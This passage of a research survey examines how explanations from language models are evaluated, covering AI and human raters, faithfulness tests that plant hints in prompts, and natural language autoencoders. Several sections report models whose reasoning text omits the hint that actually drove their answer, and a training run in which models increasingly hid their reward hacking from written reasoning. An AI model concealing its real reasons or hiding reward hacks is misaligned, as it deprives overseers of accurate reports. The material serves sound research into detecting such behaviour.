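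An explanation of a wrong prediction can still be consistent with that prediction. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that a simple classifier used as evidence for or against a label. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more of the words that counted against the label. But the classifier seems to have scored words relative to its own label, not DeepSeek-R1's. On a two-label task, when the classifier was right and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, words that counted against the classifier's label supported DeepSeek-R1's label, so explanations that mentioned them were consistent with the wrong prediction.

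Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, argue that an explanation can strongly support a label and yet depend on different parts of the input than the answer did. They estimated how much each word of a question influenced a model's answer and how much it influenced the explanation, then compared the two rankings. For each commonsense question, Llama 3.1 wrote five explanations of the same answer. The correlation between the rankings averaged 0.32 for the best of the five and 0.05 for the worst. These figures depend heavily on how influence is estimated. A different method raised the average over all five explanations from 0.18 to 0.42. With both methods, some explanations of an answer matched the model's use of the question much better than others. Where the researchers compared right and wrong answers, the match was about as close for both.

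## Language models as raters in the ACORN study

Researchers can put most of the questions in these studies to a language model instead of a person, which is much faster and cheaper. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a model's answers match people's on different aspects of an explanation.

### 3,500 explanations and eight aspects

ACORN is a collection of 3,500 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense. People wrote 2,000 of them and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000. The other 500 are human explanations that GPT-3.5 polished. Quality varies widely across the collection. Explanations from COSe, the weak human baseline in the RExC study, averaged 1.89 stars out of 5, while a set that people wrote with care for ACORN averaged 4.32.

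Raters answered eight questions about each explanation:

| Aspect | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Which answer does it justify? | One of the options, or none |
| Overall | How good is it overall? | 1 to 5 stars |
| Well-written | Is it coherent, grammatical and fluent? | Yes, no |
| Related | Is it relevant to the question and answer? | Yes, no |
| Factual | Are the stated facts generally true? | Yes, no, not applicable |
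| New information | How much new information supports the answer? | None, some, sufficient, ample |
| Unnecessary information | Does it contain any unnecessary statements? | Yes, no |
| Contrastive | Does it clearly show the difference between the answers? | Yes, no |

One question was why a woman woke up, and the options were that she took sleeping pills or that her husband was snoring. GPT-3.5's explanation was that sleeping pills are a direct cause of waking and a snoring husband only an indirect one. Most raters found this well written and contrastive but false, and it got one star.

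"New information" is close to what this report calls informativeness, and "factual" covers part of correctness. "Supports" measures consistency with the prediction, because a researcher can compare the raters' choice with the model's answer. Brassard and colleagues link "supports" to faithfulness in one place and to consistency in another, but consistency is the better name.

The researchers hand-picked 28 crowdworkers as raters after a qualification test and trial rounds. Five of them rated each explanation, which gave 140,000 ratings. The researchers combined the five ratings by majority vote and settled ties in favor of the better label.

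### Replacing one person with a model

To test a model as a rater, Brassard and colleagues replaced one of the five people, chosen at random, with the model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. If alpha stays the same, the model agrees with people about as much as they usually agree with each other. If alpha falls, the model agrees with them less than that. If it rises, the model's ratings are closer to the majority's than the average person's are, though this doesn't mean they are better ratings.

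GPT-4 came closest to the human majority on average. The table shows the effect of replacing one person with GPT-4, and the rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the majority vote of all five people:

| Aspect | Alpha, five people | Alpha, four people and GPT-4 | GPT-4's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.784 | 0.812 | 0.95 |
| Supports | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.90 |
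| Related | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.78 |
| Overall | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.74 |
| New information | 0.442 | 0.476 | 0.69 |
| Factual | 0.399 | 0.427 | 0.68 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.53 |
| Well-written | 0.365 | 0.346 | 0.52 |

GPT-4's correlations average 0.72. The paper's abstract gives their range as 0.53 to 0.95, although the lowest is 0.52.

Other models did worse. According to the abstract, replacing a person with a model lowered agreement more often than not, and the full results show that this happened in 60 of 104 cases across all 13 models. The six models with the highest correlations, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, raised agreement in 32 of 48 cases, while the other seven raised it in only 12 of 56.

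The test is also lenient because replacing one of five raters changes only four of the ten pairs. The other six are still pairs of people, which limits how much even a poor model can lower alpha. When Google's PaLM 2 replaced a person, alpha for "contrastive" fell from 0.784 to 0.649. If the people agreed with each other as much as before, PaLM 2's agreement with them must have been only about 0.45.

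### Easy and hard aspects

The models did best on the aspects where people agreed most. This is partly unavoidable, because a majority vote is a noisy target when people disagree. Skewed answers don't explain why people agreed so little on writing quality. Answers were more skewed for "related", where the majority answered "yes" for 93% of explanations, than for "well-written", where it did so for 72%, yet people agreed much more on "related".

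"Contrastive" may have been easy to rate because of how the researchers assembled the collection. In three of its eight subsets, about 95% of explanations are contrastive, and in the other five at most 2% are. A rater who learned to recognize the style of each subset would get nearly every item right. The high correlation for "supports" is also hard to interpret, because its answers are option letters. These have no natural order, so a rank correlation arbitrarily treats some wrong choices as worse than others.

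All 13 models had difficulty rating unnecessary information, and each lowered agreement between raters on it. To judge whether a statement is unnecessary, a rater has to decide what the reader already knows, but neither people nor models are told who the reader is.

The overall star rating seems to depend mostly on how much new information an explanation adds. Brassard and colleagues trained a model to predict the stars from the other seven aspects, and new information accounted for 58% of its predictive power, factual accuracy for 20% and support for the right answer for only 2%. These shares are rough because the aspects overlap. For example, an explanation that supports no answer can hardly contain new information in support of one. Still, a high overall rating from people or models is poor evidence that an explanation is consistent with the prediction.

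### Adding a model to a small panel

The researchers also tested whether a model could make up for missing raters. The majority vote of four people had a correlation of 0.91 with the majority vote of all five, and adding a model made no difference. With three people the correlation was 0.86, and adding any of the models lowered it. With two it was 0.81, and adding GPT-4 raised it to 0.83.

The rule for ties may explain part of this pattern. When two people disagree, their votes tie and the rule automatically picks the better label, so a third vote from any competent rater should help. A fourth vote can turn a two-to-one majority into a tie, which the rule again settles in favor of the better label. The correlations for people alone are also somewhat too high, because their votes are part of the five-person majority they are compared with, while GPT-4's are not.

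### ChatGPT on coarse and fine scales

The ACORN raters were carefully selected, and another study suggests how much that matters. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) had 300 human-written explanations rated for informativeness and clarity on a scale from 1 to 7. A third of the explanations came from e-SNLI, a third were PolitiFact justifications and a third explained why a post was hateful.

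The researchers first hired crowdworkers in the United States with at least 5,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 98% or more. Alpha was only 0.139, so they discarded the ratings and hired seven graduate students as research assistants. Three assistants rated each explanation, and alpha rose to 0.721.

The crowdworkers' carelessness probably explains much of the difference, but the assistants' training also contributed. The assistants studied examples of low, moderate and high quality, and had to match the researchers' answers on at least nine of ten test questions. Some of their agreement therefore reflects a standard they had just learned, so a model whose ratings match theirs is also matching that standard.

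ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, rated each explanation three times, and the researchers averaged its scores. This took two hours and cost $2, compared with 30 hours and $450 for the assistants. Alpha between ChatGPT's three ratings was 0.743, so they agreed with each other about as closely as the assistants' ratings did.

Huang and colleagues then compared ChatGPT's scores with the assistants' on scales of two, three and seven levels. They used weighted F1, an accuracy-like measure with a maximum of 1. As a baseline, they calculated what a rater would score by always giving the most common answer. These are the averages over the three datasets and two criteria:

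| Scale | ChatGPT | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 0.937 | 0.830 |
| Low, moderate or high | 0.805 | 0.632 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.503 | 0.265 |

ChatGPT's best result fell from 1.00 on the two-level scale to 0.58 on the seven-level scale. Coarse scales are easier for any rater, and ChatGPT's lead over the baseline was largest on the finest scale, yet Huang and colleagues conclude that it performs well only on coarse scales. For explanations of hateful posts, its two-level ratings were no better than rating every explanation "high".

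The seven-level result also looks worse than it is, because F1 treats a rating of 5 instead of 6 as completely wrong. ChatGPT's typical error on that scale was less than one point.

### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

All of these models are old, and newer studies have tested stronger ones. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric and applied it to explanations from people and six language models. Their dataset is called CUBE. The rubric sorts explanations into three main types. A commentary states a choice and a reason, a justification adds evidence, and an argument further adds emotional language or signs of the writer's attitude, such as hedges. An explanation without a choice or a reason is labeled "none". Each type has its own quality requirements, such as conciseness for commentaries and plausible evidence for justifications.

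Two experts and the same six models rated 920 explanations. By the researchers' first measure, agreement on the type of explanation was 0.860 between the experts and ranged from 0.788 to 0.842 between the models and the experts. The models' scores are close to the experts', but the measure gives partial credit for near misses and does not correct for chance. Command R+ scored 0.831 by labeling 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications, much as observer C in the York example answered "no" to everything.

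The researchers noticed the problem and added a second measure that penalizes overuse of one label. On this measure, GPT-4o came first with 0.476 and Command R+ came last with 0.346. The experts' agreement of 0.860 is also less impressive than it looks. One expert labeled 221 explanations as arguments and the other labeled 422. Their totals imply that they chose different types for at least 206 of the 920 explanations.

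*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared explanation ratings from 38 people with ratings from 38 runs each of GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The explanations showed either which measurements of an iris flower had influenced a classifier or which known flowers the iris resembled, and were not free text. All the judges rated having an explanation differently from having none, but the models' ratings often differed significantly from people's. The researchers conclude that models can't yet replace human judges.

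GPT-4o also distinguished the kinds of explanation far more sharply than people did, with test statistics more than 100 times as large. Repeated runs of one model vary much less than 38 different people do, which raises the test statistics without making GPT-4o a more perceptive judge.

*XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.693 between GPT-5.4's ratings and those of 48 people. The explanations again came from methods that highlight important inputs or show how to change a prediction. The correlation is close to GPT-4's average of 0.72 on ACORN, but the materials differ too much for the comparison to show whether models have improved.

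Smaller studies from 2026 suggest that agreement between models and people still depends on the criterion. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* used 24 explanations of software failures and 12 participants. Models matched people well on whether an explanation gave the cause and what to do about it, but less well on brevity, on which the participants never agreed unanimously. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* reports a kappa of 0.48 between models and people on whether an explainer had a sound plan for checking its claims. People also agreed less with each other on this question, and the researchers left it out of their official score.

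*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reported weaker results when it compared models with one legal expert on 30 documents. The better models reached kappas of about 0.2 to 0.4, but the confidence intervals were too wide for these values to be reliable.

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between three models' ratings of natural-language explanations and people's ratings in a user study. The highest correlation was 0.498, with a p-value of 0.10, which implies about 12 data points. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the study can't rule out fairly good agreement. It does show that agreement between models is no substitute for agreement with people. Two of the models had a correlation of 0.862 with each other on trustworthiness, while the third had almost none with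 either.

Language models can now replace human raters on fairly concrete questions, such as which answer an explanation supports, if researchers first check the models' ratings against human ratings of similar material. The evidence that models can do this is much weaker for brevity and other matters of taste, where people disagree.

### What a model rater inherits

A model trained or chosen to match human ratings will fail to capture whatever those ratings leave out, even if it matches them perfectly. Researchers usually choose model raters this way. Brassard and colleagues kept the prompt that produced the highest correlation with the human majority, and Galvan-Sosa and colleagues picked GPT-4o as their third evaluator because it most closely matched the experts.

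Kumar and Talukdar's raters hardly distinguished a system whose labels depended on the content of its explanations from one whose labels mostly didn't. A model that reproduced their ratings exactly wouldn't separate the two systems any better. A more intelligent model wouldn't necessarily help, because if it is given only the input, the label and the explanation, it has no more evidence than the raters had about how the system produced the label.

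Asking a language model about faithfulness directly is not enough either. Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely each explanation reflected the real reasoning of the model it explained. The ratings were weakly and negatively correlated (−0.127) with the results of a test that removes the supposedly important inputs and measures how much the output changes. Removal tests have flaws too, but a rater that could detect faithfulness should have done better.

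Asking a different question about an explanation can sometimes reveal a flaw that a rating misses. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of why a set of rules denied someone's request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. The explanation was true but mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would be turned down again. When several rules barred a request, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason had this defect.

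Model raters passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong model detected the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. It could do this because it could check the explanation against written rules. A neural network has no such rules, so a model rater would need evidence of how the network behaves, for instance from testing whether the explanation helps it predict the network's answers to new inputs.

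## Asking raters whether an explanation gives the model's real reason

People who see only an input, a prediction and an explanation lack this kind of evidence too, but some researchers have asked them about faithfulness. A clear example is *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction*, the 2021 study with two postgraduate medical students. Its system, PEGNET, answers multiple-choice questions from Chinese medical exams and generates an explanation with each answer.

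### Two students and the "true machinery"

The researchers gave each student 50 random questions from the test set. For each question, the student saw the five options, the correct answer, and the answers and explanations from two sources. The student recorded a win, a loss or a tie on fluency, informativeness, repetition and "causality (i.e., faithfulness)".

The paper's definition of causality combines two questions: how reasonable the connection is between the explanation and the predicted answer, and whether the explanation accurately describes "the true machinery of the model's prediction". Medical students could judge the connection by reading, but to judge whether the description was accurate, they would have needed to know how PEGNET chose its answer, and the materials they had didn't show that.

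These are the results for causality:

| PEGNET's explanations compared with | PEGNET better | PEGNET worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations by medical experts | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| A generator that only writes explanations | 24% | 14% | 62% |
| WT5, one network that generates both answer and explanation | 40% | 8% | 52% |

Cohen's kappa for causality was 0.4517, which the paper calls moderate agreement. It was the highest of the four questions, with the other three between 0.33 and 0.44. If this kappa covers all three comparisons together, and the students gave each answer about as often as one another, they agreed about 66% of the time, compared with 38% expected by chance.

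So the students were responding to something they both saw in the texts. The comparison with medical experts suggests that it wasn't faithfulness. The experts wrote their explanations for the dataset, to show why the correct option was correct, not to describe PEGNET. Their explanations could match how PEGNET works only by luck, yet the students preferred them to PEGNET's own more than three times as often as the reverse. This result makes sense if the students were judging how well each text justified an answer.

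The comparison with WT5 supports the same conclusion. PEGNET has two separate networks, a classifier that picks the answer and a generator that writes the explanation. Training encourages the two to agree, but after training the generator does not receive the classifier's answer. WT5 generates both the answer and the explanation with one network, so its explanations are, if anything, more closely connected to its answers. The students still preferred PEGNET by 40% to 8%.

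A more likely reason for this preference is that PEGNET answered 62.8% of the test questions correctly and WT5 only 43.8%, and the students could see which answers were right. The explanations themselves seem to have been about equally informative. When a separate model answered the questions from the explanations, without seeing the questions, it got 39.67% right with PEGNET's explanations and 39.26% with WT5's, a difference of one question out of 242.

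Raters can detect some explanations that don't give the model's real reason just by reading them. In one case, PEGNET chose levofloxacin tablets, but its explanation was that aspirin effervescent tablets may cause gastric ulcers, which related to the correct answer instead. A careful reader will notice that this is hardly the reason for choosing levofloxacin. Such inconsistencies made up 18.6% of the cases in which PEGNET lost to the experts on causality. But if the generator had happened to write a sensible sentence about levofloxacin, the students rating it would have had nothing to object to, even though the generator would have had just as little information about the classifier's choice.

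### Jacovi and Goldberg's objection

Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against this kind of test a year earlier. They argued that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. For similar reasons, researchers can't collect a set of true explanations to score the model's explanations against.

They also advise against using correct answers in a test of faithfulness. A good test should work equally well on wrong predictions, because the model reaches those by some process too. Raters who know the right answer will tend to judge an explanation by how the model should have reasoned, so their ratings again measure plausibility. The medical study relied on human judgement and also showed raters the correct answers.

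Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The explanation may affect the sentence if the judge believes it reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could be the worst case, since an unconvincing one would at least make the judge cautious.

The claim that people can't judge faithfulness is slightly too broad. A researcher who has built a model around a known rule can check whether an explanation gives that rule. The objection still holds for ordinary raters, including the two medical students, because they have no independent knowledge of the model.

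Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates what the model did, so on some inputs it will diverge from the model's process. If researchers treat faithfulness as all or nothing, they can refute almost any method with one counterexample, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method could be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for others.

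Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree makes it easier to achieve, but doesn't help raters judge it. A rater who can't tell whether an explanation is faithful also can't tell whether it is 60% or 90% faithful.

### The same text from different processes

The objection applies even to careful raters who aren't swayed by good prose. Suppose models A and B give the same prediction and the same explanation for every input in a study. For the truck pair, both predict entailment and explain that leaning over a truck implies touching it. Model A based its label on the leaning, while model B based its label on the wording of "A man is touching a truck", and a separate generator then wrote B's explanation. The explanation is therefore faithful for A but not for B.

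Raters see the input, the prediction and the explanation, and these are identical for the two models. A rating can depend on what the rater sees, on the rater's knowledge and mood, and on the instructions:

rating = f(input, prediction, explanation, rater, instructions)

The formula doesn't include the model's process, so a rater is as likely to give any particular score to A's explanation as to B's. Over the whole study, the two models will have the same average scores and the same kappa, apart from chance variation between rounds of rating. Neither the scores nor the kappa can therefore show which model is faithful.

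Better rating procedures don't help raters tell whether an explanation gives the model's real reason. Hiring more raters makes the averages more precise, and training them may raise kappa, but these improvements are the same for both models. Asking about faithfulness by name, as the medical study did, doesn't help either, because raters still have the same evidence.

Exact twins like A and B are rare among real systems, although the two versions of NILE, which raters hardly distinguished, came fairly close. Simple arithmetic provides exact twins. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

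42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that works this way prints its earlier results and then 42. Another program could print the same six numbers by computing each one from the previous number alone. At this point in the sequence, it would multiply 14 by 3 to get 42. As Levy and colleagues point out, a reader can guess the computation from the sequence but can't be sure of it.

Levy and colleagues argue that the reasoning steps a language model writes can be necessary for its answer and still omit most of the computation. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens and rereads everything written so far before adding the next one, so it can use results from earlier steps in later ones. It may also use the steps in a way that a reader wouldn't expect. They imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11,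 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and correctly report 42. A rater would mark nearly every step as wrong, although the program used them to compute its answer. Levy and colleagues also cite a test in which people who read reasoning text failed to identify which steps had influenced others.

The argument depends on twins being possible, meaning that A and B can use different processes and still agree on every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a contrary assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They set out this assumption without defending it, and the Catalan programs are a counterexample unless "the same process" just means "the same outputs".

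The assumption is partly true, however, because A and B only have to match on the inputs in the study and will probably differ on others. If the man in the orange vest were standing across the street from the truck, A should change its label, while B would still predict entailment because the hypothesis is the same. Researchers can therefore often tell the two models apart by changing the input and comparing their predictions, even though they can't do so from ratings of the original explanations.

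### When ratings could still be evidence

High ratings can be useful evidence of faithfulness even though, as the argument proves, they don't guarantee it. A teacher who reads a student's correct mathematical proof is usually right to think the student understood it, although the student could have memorized it. Similarly, if a model can rarely write a good explanation unless it went through the process the explanation describes, a high rating makes it more likely that the explanation is faithful. This seems to be the best defence of using ratings as evidence of transparency.

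A rater's acceptance is stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful when raters accept fewer unfaithful ones. Suppose that half of a model's explanations are faithful and that raters accept 90% of those. If they accept 30% of the unfaithful ones, an accepted explanation has a 75% chance of being faithful. If they accept 85% of the unfaithful ones, the chance is 51%, barely higher than the 50% chance before rating. A paper that reports only how many explanations raters accepted does not give separate acceptance rates for faithful and unfaithful explanations.

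To estimate these rates, researchers would need explanations whose faithfulness they know from evidence other than the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly require that a check on an explanation be independent of it and able to refute it. They would credit an explanation in proportion to how many of its implications about the model's behaviour prove correct when tested.

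The faithful and unfaithful explanations would also have to accompany equally accurate predictions, because otherwise the ratings might only reflect accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation. Since the words accompany right answers, the explanations would help people make better decisions, even though every explanation is unfaithful.

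Finally, the result would have to hold for the model and kind of input that a paper makes claims about. Unfaithful explanations matter most when a model has a bad reason for its prediction, so a good result on ordinary inputs wouldn't be enough.

None of the rating studies so far meets all of these conditions. The hypothesis-only control on e-SNLI offers some support, but it concerns what the generator needs, not what determined the label. GPT-3 is a partial counterexample, because it wrote acceptable explanations for answers it wouldn't have chosen. The defence has also become less plausible as models have got better at writing good reasons for any answer, because a good reason then reveals less about how the model reached its answer. In 2018, the label-first model on e-SNLI usually failed to explain even its correct labels well.

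### Planting the reason

Researchers can learn one real cause of a model's answer by adding it to the prompt themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask again with an addition that favors a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the addition probably caused the switch. The researchers can then check whether the model's explanation mentions the addition.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method for reasoning text in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that their ways of biasing the prompts included arranging the answers to the worked examples in a positional pattern and attributing an answer to an authority. On the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning texts did not mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues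 used a wider range of hints in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning text 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young applied the method to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without hints and then again with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. An answer counted as influenced if the model switched to the one the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of written hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

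By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with the size of the model. It also varied with the hint. The last column of the table shows a second way of judging the same texts, which first looks for set phrases and sends only the texts without a match to a panel of three language models:

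| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
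| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All written hints | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

These rates vary by model and type of input, so they come close to the degrees of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 98.1% of the hints based on unauthorized access, so a user might reasonably trust its reasoning text on that point without trusting it on everything. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged only 13.9% of the hints about an earlier conversation.

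Some of the lower rates are probably underestimates, because a model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint and then have nothing to acknowledge. Young also reordered the options to put the wrong answer first, and only 186 answers switched to it. If all of those switches were accidental, and equally many accidents are among the 650 answers counted as influenced by the supposed earlier conversation, the acknowledgement rate for the remaining 464 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

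The hints were also blunter than those of Chen and colleagues, which may have made them easier to mention. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier 39%, though the model version and judging method may also have differed.

### How the judge changes the result

Young examined the judging methods in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). Searching for set phrases alone gave an overall rate of 74.4%, adding the panel raised it to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 put it at 69.7%. All three methods judged the same 10,276 texts. Cohen's kappa between Claude Sonnet 4 and the combination of phrases and panel was 0.28 overall and just 0.06 for the hints about a professor:

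| | Claude Sonnet 4: acknowledged | Claude Sonnet 4: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases and panel: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 |
| Phrases and panel: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 |

The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these texts, but they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. In nearly all of the disagreements, the phrase search counted a text as an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The phrase search counts any text that contains a phrase like "the professor said", while Claude Sonnet 4 had instructions to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. For example, a model might write that a professor favors C, work through the problem and conclude that C is correct. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a reader who wants the real reason should not, because the text presents the calculation as the reason for an answer that changed when the hint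 was added.

The choice of method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with phrases and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with these changes.

Nobody labelled the texts by hand, so it is unclear how accurate Claude Sonnet 4's stricter verdicts are. But its task was much easier than the medical students', because it had to decide what a text conveyed about a cause the researcher had planted, whereas the students had to work out the cause from the text.

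The method tests for one omission at a time, so an explanation that acknowledges a hint can still be unfaithful. It could mention the professor and misdescribe everything else. An explanation could also reflect a hint's influence indirectly without naming it, as Young notes.

The final answer a user sees may be less complete than the reasoning text. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognized, which may be too strong, because the prompt asked for exactly one answer and a short reply leaves out most things. Someone who rates only the final answer would still usually have no sign that a hint was involved.

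### What planted hints mean for ratings

The defence of ratings needs an independent record of a cause. Young's texts have one, but nobody rated how good the texts were, so we still don't know whether raters would prefer the ones that acknowledge the hint. They might prefer the ones that don't, because "The answer key lists C" is a poor justification for a medical or scientific answer, while an invented derivation of C at least looks like an argument.

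A study of this question would have to hide the correct answers from raters. The hints always pointed to wrong answers, so raters who saw the correct ones would mark down every explanation, whether or not it acknowledged the hint.

Hints that point to the right answer are a harder test. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Some of the helpful hints may have made no difference because the model could have solved those puzzles without them. But if a hint did supply the answer, the model could still write a valid derivation of it. Raters could then give the derivation full marks for correctness, informativeness and consistency with the prediction, even though it was not why the model gave that answer.

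Training can also weaken any link between good-looking text and a good process. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) became 61% less frequent, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A rater who compared texts from the start and end of that run would probably have thought the model was improving.

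### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

Researchers might avoid this problem by translating a model's internal activity into words instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed one such method, natural language autoencoders, in 2026. One copy of the model turns an activation, a list of numbers representing the model's internal state at some point, into a short English description. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

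Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an internal state without explaining it. Their example is a description of a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only those words to find the right activation, so the reconstruction could be about as good if the part about softening bad news were false or missing. Like a rating, the reconstruction score can be high even when the description isn't true of the process.

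They contrast this with intervention, in which researchers change an internal state and observe what the model does. Researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the original activity had not represented the state, replacing it should not have changed the answer in this way.

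Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to treat their descriptions as hypotheses, look for recurring themes in them and check them by other methods, as they did in their own case studies. When a description suggested that a model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they changed that word to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version of the description and used the difference between the two activations to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

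Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available when people most want the descriptions, such as when they suspect a model has a hidden goal. For a model in ordinary use, researchers have no independent record of its goals to compare with a description. They can plant a hidden goal in a test model, much as Young planted hints, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an automated auditor with access to the descriptions uncovered one. This is good evidence that the descriptions can help find planted goals, but it is uncertain whether they would be as reliable for a goal a model acquired by accident in training.

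## Whether highly rated explanations are more useful

An explanation that people rate highly could help them find the right answer even if it doesn't show how the model reached its prediction. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, where another model had to use the explanations.

### Two generators and a classifier

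The researchers trained two versions of GPT-2. The explanation-only model learned only to write explanations. The answer-and-explain model also learned to predict the label, using most of the same network for both tasks.

The two datasets were e-SNLI and ECQA. ECQA contains commonsense questions with five options each, and people wrote explanations of why each option was right or wrong. The generators saw one option at a time, and the label was "justify" for a correct option and "refute" for a wrong one.

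A third model, the classifier BERT, then predicted the label from the input and an explanation. On ECQA, its answer to a question was the option with the highest score for "justify". An explanation that is useful in this sense should make the classifier more accurate than it is with the input alone.

Three of the paper's authors rated the explanations for 200 random items from each dataset. They answered yes or no to five questions: whether the explanation was well formed, whether it supported the label, whether it was factually correct, whether it gave a valid line of reasoning to the label, and whether it added new information. The table shows the share of "yes" answers, the similarity to human explanations (by BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares meanings as well as words) and the accuracy of a classifier that had practised on explanations from the same generator:

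| | ECQA, explanation-only | ECQA, answer-and-explain | e-SNLI, explanation-only | e-SNLI, answer-and-explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 57.3% | 60.7% | 86.8% | 83.0% |
| Supports the label | 51.3% | 32.0% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Valid reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% | 67.0% | 68.8% |
| New information | 12.6% | 21.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Similarity to human explanations | 0.311 | 0.250 | 0.399 | 0.401 |
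| Classifier's accuracy | 46.0% | 46.8% | 86.6% | 86.3% |

On ECQA, raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in the explanation-only model's texts as in the others, but these texts helped the classifier no more. The classifier got 33.8% of the questions right without an explanation, and both kinds of text raised its accuracy by 12 or 13 points.

ECQA is the only dataset on which the explanation-only model's texts scored higher on validity, factual correctness and similarity to human explanations, though the paper's abstract reports this result without qualification. On e-SNLI, the ratings were about level or slightly favored the other model, and the classifier did worse with either kind of explanation than the 89.8% it scored without them.

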